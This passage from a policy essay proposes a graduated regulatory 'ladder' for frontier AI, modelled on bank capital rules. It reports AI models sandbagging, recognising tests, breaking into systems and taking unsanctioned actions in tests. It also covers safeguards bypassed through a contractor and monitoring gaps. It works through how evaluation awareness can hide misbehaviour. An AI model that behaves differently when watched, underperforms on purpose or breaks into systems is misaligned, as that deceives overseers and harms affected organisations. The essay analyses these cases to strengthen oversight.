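The first rung should use the sensitive test, because a false alarm there can be cheap. If each false alarm led only to $2 million of further testing, the 28.5 false alarms would cost $57 million. If each one halted a project at a cost of $300 million, they would cost more than $8.5 billion, and the regulator would soon come under pressure to make the test less sensitive. Requiring a second test before the last rung would cut the cost of wrongful halts to about $860 million.

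That seems to favour demanding strong proof before a halt, but the size of the possible harm favours acting on weaker proof. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, a halt that costs $300 million is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 3 percent. All the flagged models exceed that threshold, and even an untested model from the group has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, so a regulator who strictly followed this arithmetic would halt every model.

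A short delay is usually better. The regulator can hold back a flagged model for the few weeks a second test takes, and reserve the long halt for models that fail again or whose developer can't rule out the danger. The regulator should demand more evidence for the last rung than for the first, but well short of certainty. The developer shouldn't be free to release the model in the meantime.

All this assumes that the regulator knows how accurate its tests are. The researchers who studied failing banks could check their forecasts against more than 5,000 failures. AI has few frontier models and very few disasters, so the first estimates of the tests' error rates will be largely guesswork. Following up alarms would show the regulator which were false, but to find dangerous models that the tests missed, it would also have to examine closely a random sample of the models that passed.

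## Testing the indicators: how AI measures could be late or wrong

Those calculations assume that a test's errors are accidental and that its results arrive in time. Neither assumption held for capital, because banks managed their ratios near a threshold and recorded losses late. We use the table to check the AI indicators for the same weaknesses. For every indicator, the developer supplies most of the figures, as a bank does for its capital ratio.

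| Indicator | What could delay it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very little | Leaving failed runs or data generation out of the total |
| Capability forecasts | Very little | Choosing a convenient trend |
| Capability evaluations | Testing after staff have started using the model | Weak tools, too few attempts, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Extent of internal use | Waiting for the next periodic report | A narrow definition of autonomous work |
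| Safeguard tests | New attacks that appear after the test | Testers who try only familiar attacks |
| Security findings | Intrusions that nobody notices | Audits that cover too little |
| Near misses and actual harm | Months before anyone searches the records | Not searching, or treating a serious event as harmless |

### Evaluations that come after internal use

A test before public release can still come late, because the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. The more capable one, called Model 2, was "heavily used" inside the company to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

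Anthropic has a review process before it uses a model internally. But under version 3.0 of its policy, it publishes a risk report only every three to six months. The report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this condition.

Outside review takes even longer. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, outsiders learned of the warning 113 days late. Within a week of the review, commentators were reading the safety documentation for the next model, Mythos 5.2.

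An evaluator with continuing access can be quicker. On the same day, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. Its earlier pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and came out 64 days after the assessment period ended. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. That seems right for a ladder, because a fixed schedule doesn't depend on when the developer chooses to release a model.

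### Tests that underestimate a model

A capability test shows what the evaluators managed to get a model to do, and somebody with better tools or more patience may get it to do more. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt reports 10 percent, which is below a trigger of 50 percent. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times and can tell which attempt worked has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of succeeding at least once.

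Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, only seven addressed it, while nine covered when or how often to test. A company whose policy omits elicitation can honestly report a low score that understates what its model can do.

Evaluators may also have too little time. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

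A test can also be too easy. Once a model passes nearly everything, the benchmark is saturated, and the score can't show how much more the model can do. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results.

METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR also relied on the model being roughly in line with the trend. That was reasonable, but a regulator most needs a warning when a model departs from the trend, and evidence from the trend is least useful in that case.

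By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about Anthropic's report. SiliconANGLE describes Anthropic's threshold for the risk from automated research as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but was less confident than before.

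A change in the pace of AI progress takes time to measure. Suppose the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would rise by 14 points a year without help from AI, and the pace then doubles to 28. After three months, the best score would have risen by 7 points instead of 3.5. That 3.5-point difference is smaller than the five-point jump that one model produced in November, so a regulator would need more than three months to be sure the pace had changed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate for its conclusion, and asked for more leading indicators.

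### Incidents that surface months later

Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three other break-ins, which it disclosed on July 30. That search missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff came across those tests while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found the January case.

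The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts and is more reassuring than the first, but the missing incident turned up only because the company was preparing records for an outsider.

Safeguards can also fail without being noticed. ai.rud.is reports that the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and that Anthropic revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk afterward. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

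Anthropic looks bad here partly because it searched for incidents and published what it found. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may never have checked, and US law does little to reveal which. Two federal agencies have been proposed for the job, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the AI standards centre CAISI, but Mehta points out that neither is charged with collecting mandatory incident reports. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but tools that developers build purely for their own use remain largely outside any formal regime.

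Prompt reporting is possible once somebody notices an incident. AISI published its account of the July incident on August 4, a week after stopping the test. A ladder should therefore require developers to give the dates when each incident happened, when they discovered it and when they reported it. A long gap before discovery suggests weak monitoring, and a long gap between discovery and reporting suggests reluctance to report.

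### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bank loan, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Mehta cites two 2024 studies, by van der Weij and colleagues and by Meinke and colleagues, as evidence that frontier models can deliberately do worse on evaluations they recognise.

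By 2026 this had become a practical problem for reviewers. In February, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, which tested whether the model would pursue aims its developer did not intend. The assessment had also missed some misaligned behaviour. In the March version of the review, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on the model's first weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence but is only available after release. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

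Test results can be hard to interpret, as the disagreement over AISI's July test shows. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop in attacks.

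A model's measured rate of misbehaviour can fall just because it recognises more of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10 percent of all others. If it recognises 80 percent of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator measures 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. Its successor has the same two rates but recognises 95 percent of the tests, so the measured rate falls to 1.45 percent. The developer appears to have roughly halved the problem, and a ladder that relied on this measure might lift a restriction.

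Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, and compare test results with records of real use. The reasoning is less trustworthy if the developer graded it during training, since the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed a good deal of such grading.

### Developers who choose the test

A developer can get a misleading result without cheating on any single test. In the previous section's example, a test missed 20 percent of dangerous models. If a developer ran five such tests on a dangerous model, and the tests' errors were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A developer allowed to submit only the most reassuring result could therefore usually submit a pass. The regulator should either name the tests in advance or require the developer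 to submit every result, including any it considers flawed.

Even then, the developer controls much of what an outsider can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

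Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

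That reassurance is fragile because each more capable model weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low. Methods that might return "low" at any level of risk wouldn't show when that reason no longer held. A ladder that placed developers on rungs according to their own overall risk ratings would have the same weakness.

METR had much better access for its November work, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors by revealing confidential information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. The secrecy may be justified, but readers have to trust METR.

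In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to supervisors embedded in banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses social ties to AI company employees and works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

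METR is willing to publish its doubts, which suggests that it doesn't automatically approve what it reviews. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because a bank can't end its supervisor's access.

### Anthropic's biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0 of the policy, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would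 catch a step change in advance.

Quick tests can't settle how risky a model is, and more informative studies take too long. By February, Anthropic's models already passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A sudden gain in ability could therefore go unconfirmed until the model that showed it was out of date.

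### A policy rewritten by the company it binds

Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The first version, from September 2023, linked capability levels to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

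Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

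The company's reasons are serious. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but its evidence was too ambiguous, and federal policy had moved towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". And if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would determine how fast AI advances.

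The obvious objection is that the commitment weakened as the thresholds got closer. Thrift regulators also had sensible-sounding reasons for lowering capital requirements when thrifts could no longer meet them. Anthropic answers that it made the change openly and before reaching the higher levels, and that defining those levels to make compliance easy would have been worse. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but it doesn't restore the commitment, because a developer that has promised only to publish its plans and explain its risks can do both and still go ahead with development.

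The new policy also makes it harder to tell when a developer has crossed a line. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether it has passed a threshold, so it asks instead for a strong argument for safety, though it concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as one. METR's criticism of the February report, the first under the new policy, suggests that this is already a problem. Mowshowitz went further and accused the company of gaslighting its readers about automated research.

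Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is sensible when the science changes this quickly, and some of the changes may have made the policy stricter. But a regulator can't compare a developer's position over time if the definition of a rung keeps changing. A developer that changes a threshold should have to report its models' results under both the old and new definitions, much as a company restates earlier accounts after changing its accounting method.

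Anthropic doesn't claim that self-regulation is enough. Version 3.0 says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. The company also set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with policies that scale with risk.

### How far the comparison with bank losses holds

AI developers have much the same incentive to delay reporting that they have reached a threshold as banks have to delay recognizing losses. In both industries the firm sees the evidence first, reports on itself, and has the most to lose from an honest report when it is near a trigger. Honest firms can also report late because of how the measures are defined. The old accounting rule made banks wait until a loss was probable before recognizing it, and a threshold defined by the pace of progress makes an AI developer wait until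 the progress has happened.

AI risk figures are harder to check afterwards than bank figures. Because a borrower eventually repays a loan or doesn't, researchers could compare the losses that analysts predicted in 2009 with what banks wrote off over the next three years. The ECB could also recalculate provisions under a rule that banks already had to follow. No accounting standard defines how much risk an AI developer was carrying on a given date, so no auditor can find that it reported too little.

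The absence of a disaster doesn't settle the question either. A decade without one would do little to show whether the chance of a disaster was 5 percent or 1 percent a year, because it would happen about 60 percent of the time in the first case and about 90 percent of the time in the second.

Auditors could still check some of the parts. A regulator could require developers to keep their old models and retest them a year later with the best tools then available. If a model scored 20 percent at release and 60 percent on the retest, a trigger at 50 percent would have missed an ability the model probably had all along. The original evaluators may have done nothing wrong, since the better tools might not have existed. But if models typically scored about 20 points higher on the retest, the regulator would have a reason to lower the trigger to 30 percent.

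## Matching restrictions to rungs: what an AI ladder could require

A well-placed trigger is useful only if the restriction that follows reduces the danger. Congress had an easier problem, because nearly every measure in section 38 protects the insurance fund from a weak bank's losses. An AI ladder has to address theft, misuse by customers, and models that act against instructions. Stronger server security, for example, would not stop a customer from getting a model's help with a cyberattack.

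### Translating the bank restrictions

| Bank restriction | Its purpose | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital restoration plan | Makes the bank show how it will recover | A safeguard plan, with dates and a test for each step | A bank can buy capital, but nobody sells a working safeguard for every danger |
| Growth limit | Stops possible losses from rising | A limit on computing power, users or tools | Better methods can still make models more capable |
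| Ban on dividends | Keeps money in the bank to absorb losses | A hold on new releases | An unreleased model doesn't absorb anyone's losses |
| Limit on brokered deposits | Cuts off the money for reckless growth | A limit on buying or renting computing power | Chips already installed keep working |
| Dismissal of managers | Removes the people who caused the problem | The same | The match is close |
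| Receivership | Ends the owners' control before the insurer has to pay | Outside control of the model, or its shutdown | Selling the model to a healthier firm leaves the danger as it was |

The dividend ban carries over to AI better than it appears to in the table. The owners of an undercapitalized bank can't take money out until they restore its capital, and a developer under a hold can't sell its new model until the safeguards are ready. Both restrictions give the people who profit from the risk a reason to fix it quickly.

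A growth limit is harder to copy from banking. It roughly caps a bank's possible losses, but freezing a developer's computing power doesn't cap capability in the same way. Suppose that every year a developer triples its training compute and better methods make each unit of compute twice as effective. Its effective compute grows sixfold a year. Under a freeze it still doubles every year, so a model that would have taken 12 months takes about 31. That is a substantial delay, but the developer's models keep getting more capable.

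*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit either the growth of developers' AI capabilities or the inputs to development. Capabilities are closer to what matters, but inputs are easier to measure, so I would make the automatic restriction a limit on inputs and check capabilities to see whether it is working.

Receivership is much less attractive for AI than for banking. After 2007 the FDIC sold most failed banks to healthier ones, so their customers had a new bank, but a dangerous model would be just as dangerous under a new owner. However, an AI regulator would rarely need to take over a whole company, because it could put one model's weights under an outside custodian and leave the developer's other products alone.

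If a bank regulator acts too late, the deposit insurance fund can still repay depositors. No equivalent fund exists to compensate people harmed when an AI safeguard fails, and money would not undo the worst harms.

### Eight restrictions

The table covers models that run only on servers the developer controls. The times are rough estimates.

| Restriction | How it lowers risk | Time to take effect | Main cost | Can the regulator undo it? |
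|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing by outsiders | Finds weaknesses before an attacker does | Weeks | Testers' time and a later release | Yes |
| Resident examiners | Lets the regulator see problems during development | Months to recruit, then continuous | Salaries and a greater risk of leaks | Yes |
| Tighter security | Makes the model harder to steal | Months to years | New facilities and slower work | Yes, but a thief keeps anything already stolen |
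| Limits on users or functions | Keeps dangerous abilities from most people | Hours to days | Lost sales and lost benefits | Yes |
| Limits on internal use | Leaves a misbehaving model less to damage | Hours to days | Slower research, including safety research | Yes |
| Pause in training | Stops the next model from becoming more capable | Hours | Idle chips and staff | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Suspension | Stops all use for a time | Hours | Customers lose a service | Yes, though some customers may not return |
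| Shutdown | Ends all use for good | Hours | The model's whole value | Not if the developer deletes every copy |

If the developer has already published the weights, most of these measures lose their force, because the regulator can't recall the downloaded copies.

Outside testing makes a model safer only if the developer has to wait for the results and fix what the testers find. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for the most advanced models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. That is a significant concession from a company that builds such models, but it doesn't cover the months when a developer uses a model internally before releasing it.

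Resident examiners could cover those months. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. The July version of a rival bill, described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would instead have each very large developer hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment. Twenty examiners at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Keeping them independent would be harder than paying for them, since the IndyMac case showed that a supervisor can end up helping a firm stay above its threshold.

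Tighter security takes so long to put in place that the regulator has to require it well before the model needs it. The cost of the strictest measures is also uncertain. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a small pilot to find out whether developers could run models under advanced security and how much it would cost.

Limits on users work faster, and developers already use them. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The limit seems to have failed on launch day. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post on the Attack Surface AI newsletter, describes a reported breach in which an unauthorized group reached the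 model through a contractor's access.

Access limits weaken as the list of approved users grows. If each approved organization has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given month, and the leaks are independent, ten organizations have about a 10 percent chance of at least one leak that month, and fifty have about a 39 percent chance.

Limits on internal use matter because some of the damage can happen inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A regulator could cut a model off from outside networks, reduce the number of agents running at once, or bar the model from particular work, such as training its successor. Mehta's safety buffers lead to similar controls and to caps on how fast a developer can expand a model's use.

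A pause in training is reversible, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one. It does not restrict models that already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, but supports speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. A ladder that can pause one developer's training run is compatible with that view.

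Much of the burden of a suspension falls on customers, some of whom may depend on the model for important work. Requiring developers to keep an older, safer model ready as a replacement would reduce the disruption and make the regulator less reluctant to order a suspension.

Shutdown should be rare, but a regulator shouldn't have to wait for a disaster to use it. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary slow or shut down a model. Two of its possible triggers are at least ten deaths and at least $100 million of damage, but others, such as a model's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order, could allow action before such harm occurs. After a shutdown, the regulator should normally keep the weights in custody instead of deleting them, since investigators may need to study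 what went wrong.

### What a hold on releases costs

Anthropic imposed a restriction of this kind on itself on November 30, 2026, when it delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

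Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. So investors don't always punish a developer for waiting. But this is weak evidence that holds do developers little financial harm, because Anthropic chose the timing and had released a record-setting model earlier the same month. Investors would probably react differently if a regulator imposed a hold on a developer that was behind its rivals and short of money.

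Anthropic also decides for itself when its progress is satisfactory. Under a mandatory ladder, somebody else would have to confirm that the safeguards worked.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is made up for this reference. It grades capability and safeguards from 0 to 4, as in the earlier example, and sets restrictions according to how far the safeguard grade falls below the capability grade. A model's safeguard grade is that of its weakest safeguard, because an attacker will look for that one. If the developer can't rule out a higher capability level, the regulator assumes the model has reached it.

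| Rung | Trigger | What the developer must do | What the regulator may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A forecast or a sensitive test suggests a shortfall within six months | File a safeguard plan within 30 days and start work on it; admit outside testers; keep the weights unpublished | Resident examiners; a security audit |
| 1 | Testers confirm a shortfall of one level | Hold the release or, if the model is already public, block the dangerous functions | Limits on internal users or tools |
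| 2 | The shortfall reaches two levels, or time runs out on rung 1 | Restrict internal use to approved tasks on an isolated network; freeze the compute for training more capable models | Withdrawal of the model from some customers |
| 3 | The shortfall reaches three levels, the model causes a serious incident, or time runs out on rung 2 | Suspend all use except safety work; pause training of more capable models | Dismissal of the managers responsible |
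| 4 | The developer can't contain the model, or defies an order | Shut down every copy and hand the weights to an outside custodian | Deletion of the weights |

| Rung | Time limit | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Six months, then a new forecast and test | Outside testers find that the safeguards match the model's capability |
| 1 | 90 days, then rung 2 | Outside testers confirm that the shortfall has gone |
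| 2 | 90 days, then rung 3 | The shortfall has gone, or is down to one level and time remains on rung 1 |
| 3 | 90 days, then rung 4 unless the regulator publishes reasons for an extension | The developer has fixed the cause, the shortfall is at most two levels, and 30 days of monitored tests pass without a repeat |
| 4 | None, but a review every 90 days | The regulator and an independent reviewer agree that the developer can control the model |

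The order of restrictions should depend as much on how quickly they can take effect as on how severe they are. Security work can take most of a year, so it starts on the watch rung, when the developer has only a forecast. Suspension takes hours, so it can wait for stronger evidence. The ban on publishing weights also belongs on the bottom rung, even though it is a serious restriction for a company that gives its models away, because a ban imposed after the weights are published would come too late.

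The time limits address an excuse made in nearly every banking case, that new capital or a merger is on its way. A developer that says a safeguard is almost ready may well be telling the truth, but it can keep the model off the market until the safeguard is ready.

### One model on the ladder

Heron is an imaginary model. It is forecast to reach capability level 3 when training ends in five months, but its developer's safeguards are currently at level 2.

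| Day | What happens | Capability | Weakest safeguard | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports the forecast | 3 expected | 2 | Watch |
| 30 | The developer files its plan and starts a 210-day security project | 3 expected | 2 | Watch |
| 150 | Training ends and tests confirm the forecast; the new misuse filters reach level 3, but security is still at 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 190 | Outside testers find a way around the filters | 3 | 1 | 2 |
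| 215 | A second test confirms the repair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 240 | The security project ends, but an auditor hasn't checked it and the 90 days are up | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 255 | The auditor confirms level 3 security, and the developer releases Heron | 3 | 3 | None |

The 90 days run from the first confirmed shortfall on day 150, and time on rung 2 doesn't restart them. Otherwise a developer could gain time by getting worse and then recovering. The last 15 days on rung 2 give the developer a good reason to book its auditor early, though they may seem petty because the security work is finished.

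Heron comes out 105 days after training ends. Without the watch rung, the security project would have started on day 150 and the auditor would have confirmed it on day 375, so the delay would have been 225 days. Starting early shortens the delay by 120 days, which saves $600 million if each day of delay costs $5 million in revenue.

If the security work costs $100 million and is useless when the forecast is wrong, starting early still pays as long as the forecast is right more than one time in seven. A developer might accept a watch rung for that reason alone, even if it disliked the rest of the ladder.

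Weaknesses like the one testers found on day 190 make publishing a model's weights dangerous. Heron's developer could repair its filters and retest them in 25 days because it controlled every copy. If it had published the weights on day 150, anyone could have kept using the unrepaired version.

### How far existing commitments go

Developers' own frameworks contain parts of this ladder. In the December 2025 versions that METR compared, six of the twelve developers set conditions for halting both deployment and development, five set conditions for halting only one, and Cohere set none. Meta made the plainest commitment, which was to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

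METR identified nine elements that recur in the frameworks, but none is a deadline for closing a shortfall or a test for lifting a halt. A developer can therefore follow its framework and still spend a year deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. The frameworks also tend to have little between requiring safeguards and halting work, so the only threat is a halt, which a company would be very reluctant to carry out.

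Several frameworks have changed since then. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, still starts from capability levels that require extra protection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and includes a procedure for investigating and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A regulator could use the same stages to decide which safeguard a developer must strengthen first.

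In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause. It now plans to address the speed of research as well as dangerous releases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will set out a policy by that date.

The closest public proposal to a graded ladder is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document that circulated in Washington in November. It would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

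| | Illustrative ladder | Developers' frameworks | Hazard-level proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the levels | A regulator | The developer | Federal agencies |
| Who checks the safeguards | Outside testers and auditors | Mostly the developer | Federal examiners inside the company |
| What happens if they fall short | Restrictions that tighten on a schedule | Often a halt to release or development | Not specified |

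Government-defined levels would fix one of the worst problems with the current frameworks, which is that each company can change its own levels. The examiners would also have full access to facilities and models, which is more than METR has had in most of its reviews. But AI development differs from laboratory work in an important way. A scientist knows which pathogen is in the sample and can prepare the right room before opening it. A developer may not know a model's hazard level until after training it, and the level can rise later as people find better ways to use the model. The proposal therefore needs something like a ladder for cases where a model reaches a hazard level before the developer has the safeguards for it.

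### Objections

A bank can raise new capital and carry on with the same business, but a developer can't make a model less capable without giving something up. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. On a day with 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, it stops 95 attempts at misuse and turns away 20,000 legitimate requests. Some of those will come from security staff trying to fix the same flaws that attackers want to exploit.

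Part of the answer is to narrow the loss. The developer can verify its customers and give trusted ones the functions it blocks for everyone else. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also lists filtering training data, which removes dangerous material before the model learns it. If this works well, the model loses little besides the dangerous skill, but it helps only with models the developer has yet to train. Some shortfalls will still have no practical remedy, and the model will have to stay on its rung, just as a bank that can't raise capital can't carry on as before.

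Restrictions could also let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic repeated this warning in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). A national ladder removes much of the problem at home because it applies to every large domestic developer, but it doesn't bind foreign ones. IAPS estimated that China was roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier.

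Restrictions differ in how much of that lead they use up. A hold on releases reduces sales, but the developer can continue its research. In the example, the ladder slowed work on Heron's successor only during the 40 days on rung 2. Even if all progress had stopped then, the delay would have used up about a sixth of a lead of seven and a half months. A long pause on rung 3 would use up much more, which is a good reason to reserve that rung for serious cases, but not to reject the lower rungs.

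I find it harder to dismiss the worry that restrictions will push work out of sight. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's hold applies to general release. A developer under that kind of hold can still use the model internally. If the ladder restricts internal use too, the developer might split a project between subsidiaries, move it abroad, or avoid running the test that would trigger a restriction. Fixed testing dates and resident examiners would make most of this difficult for a large company, but would do much less to stop a small one that nobody has thought to examine, particularly as the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

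The early rungs may also give false comfort. Silicon Valley Bank was "well capitalized" until the week it failed, and a developer with a clean record on an AI ladder would mention it to customers. The regulator should describe such a developer as having no confirmed shortfall, and publish what it tested and when. It should also avoid rungs that require only paperwork. Even if the plan required on the watch rung turned out to be worthless, the developer would have kept the weights off the internet and let outside testers in.

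## Making the ladder bind: who decides, how fast, and how restrictions end

The illustrative ladder depends on a regulator with the legal power to impose each restriction and a duty to use it. No US agency has both for AI. In June 2026 the federal government nevertheless used export law to restrict two of the most capable models.

### From voluntary testing to a cut-off

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer some frontier models for national-security assessments before release. The final order requested 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The order also bars agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products, according to Defense One (2026).

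Later that month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the US had never applied export controls directly to model weights before. Export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so the requirement barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic objected but complied by cutting off all its customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which were foreign.

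On the illustrative ladder, a public model whose safeguards can be bypassed would normally be on rung 1 or 2. The developer would have to block the dangerous functions and perhaps withdraw the model from some customers. In June, the models went from voluntary testing to no service, without a deadline for repairs or a limit on particular functions in between.

The department may have had good reasons to hurry. Attackers can use a known weakness immediately, and export law is one of the few fast tools the government has. The department can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without first making a general rule. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review, and the department doesn't have to state in advance what would end the requirement. Access to the models later returned, and in November Anthropic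 released a successor, Fable 5.2, but other developers still had little way of knowing what would lead the department to send another letter.

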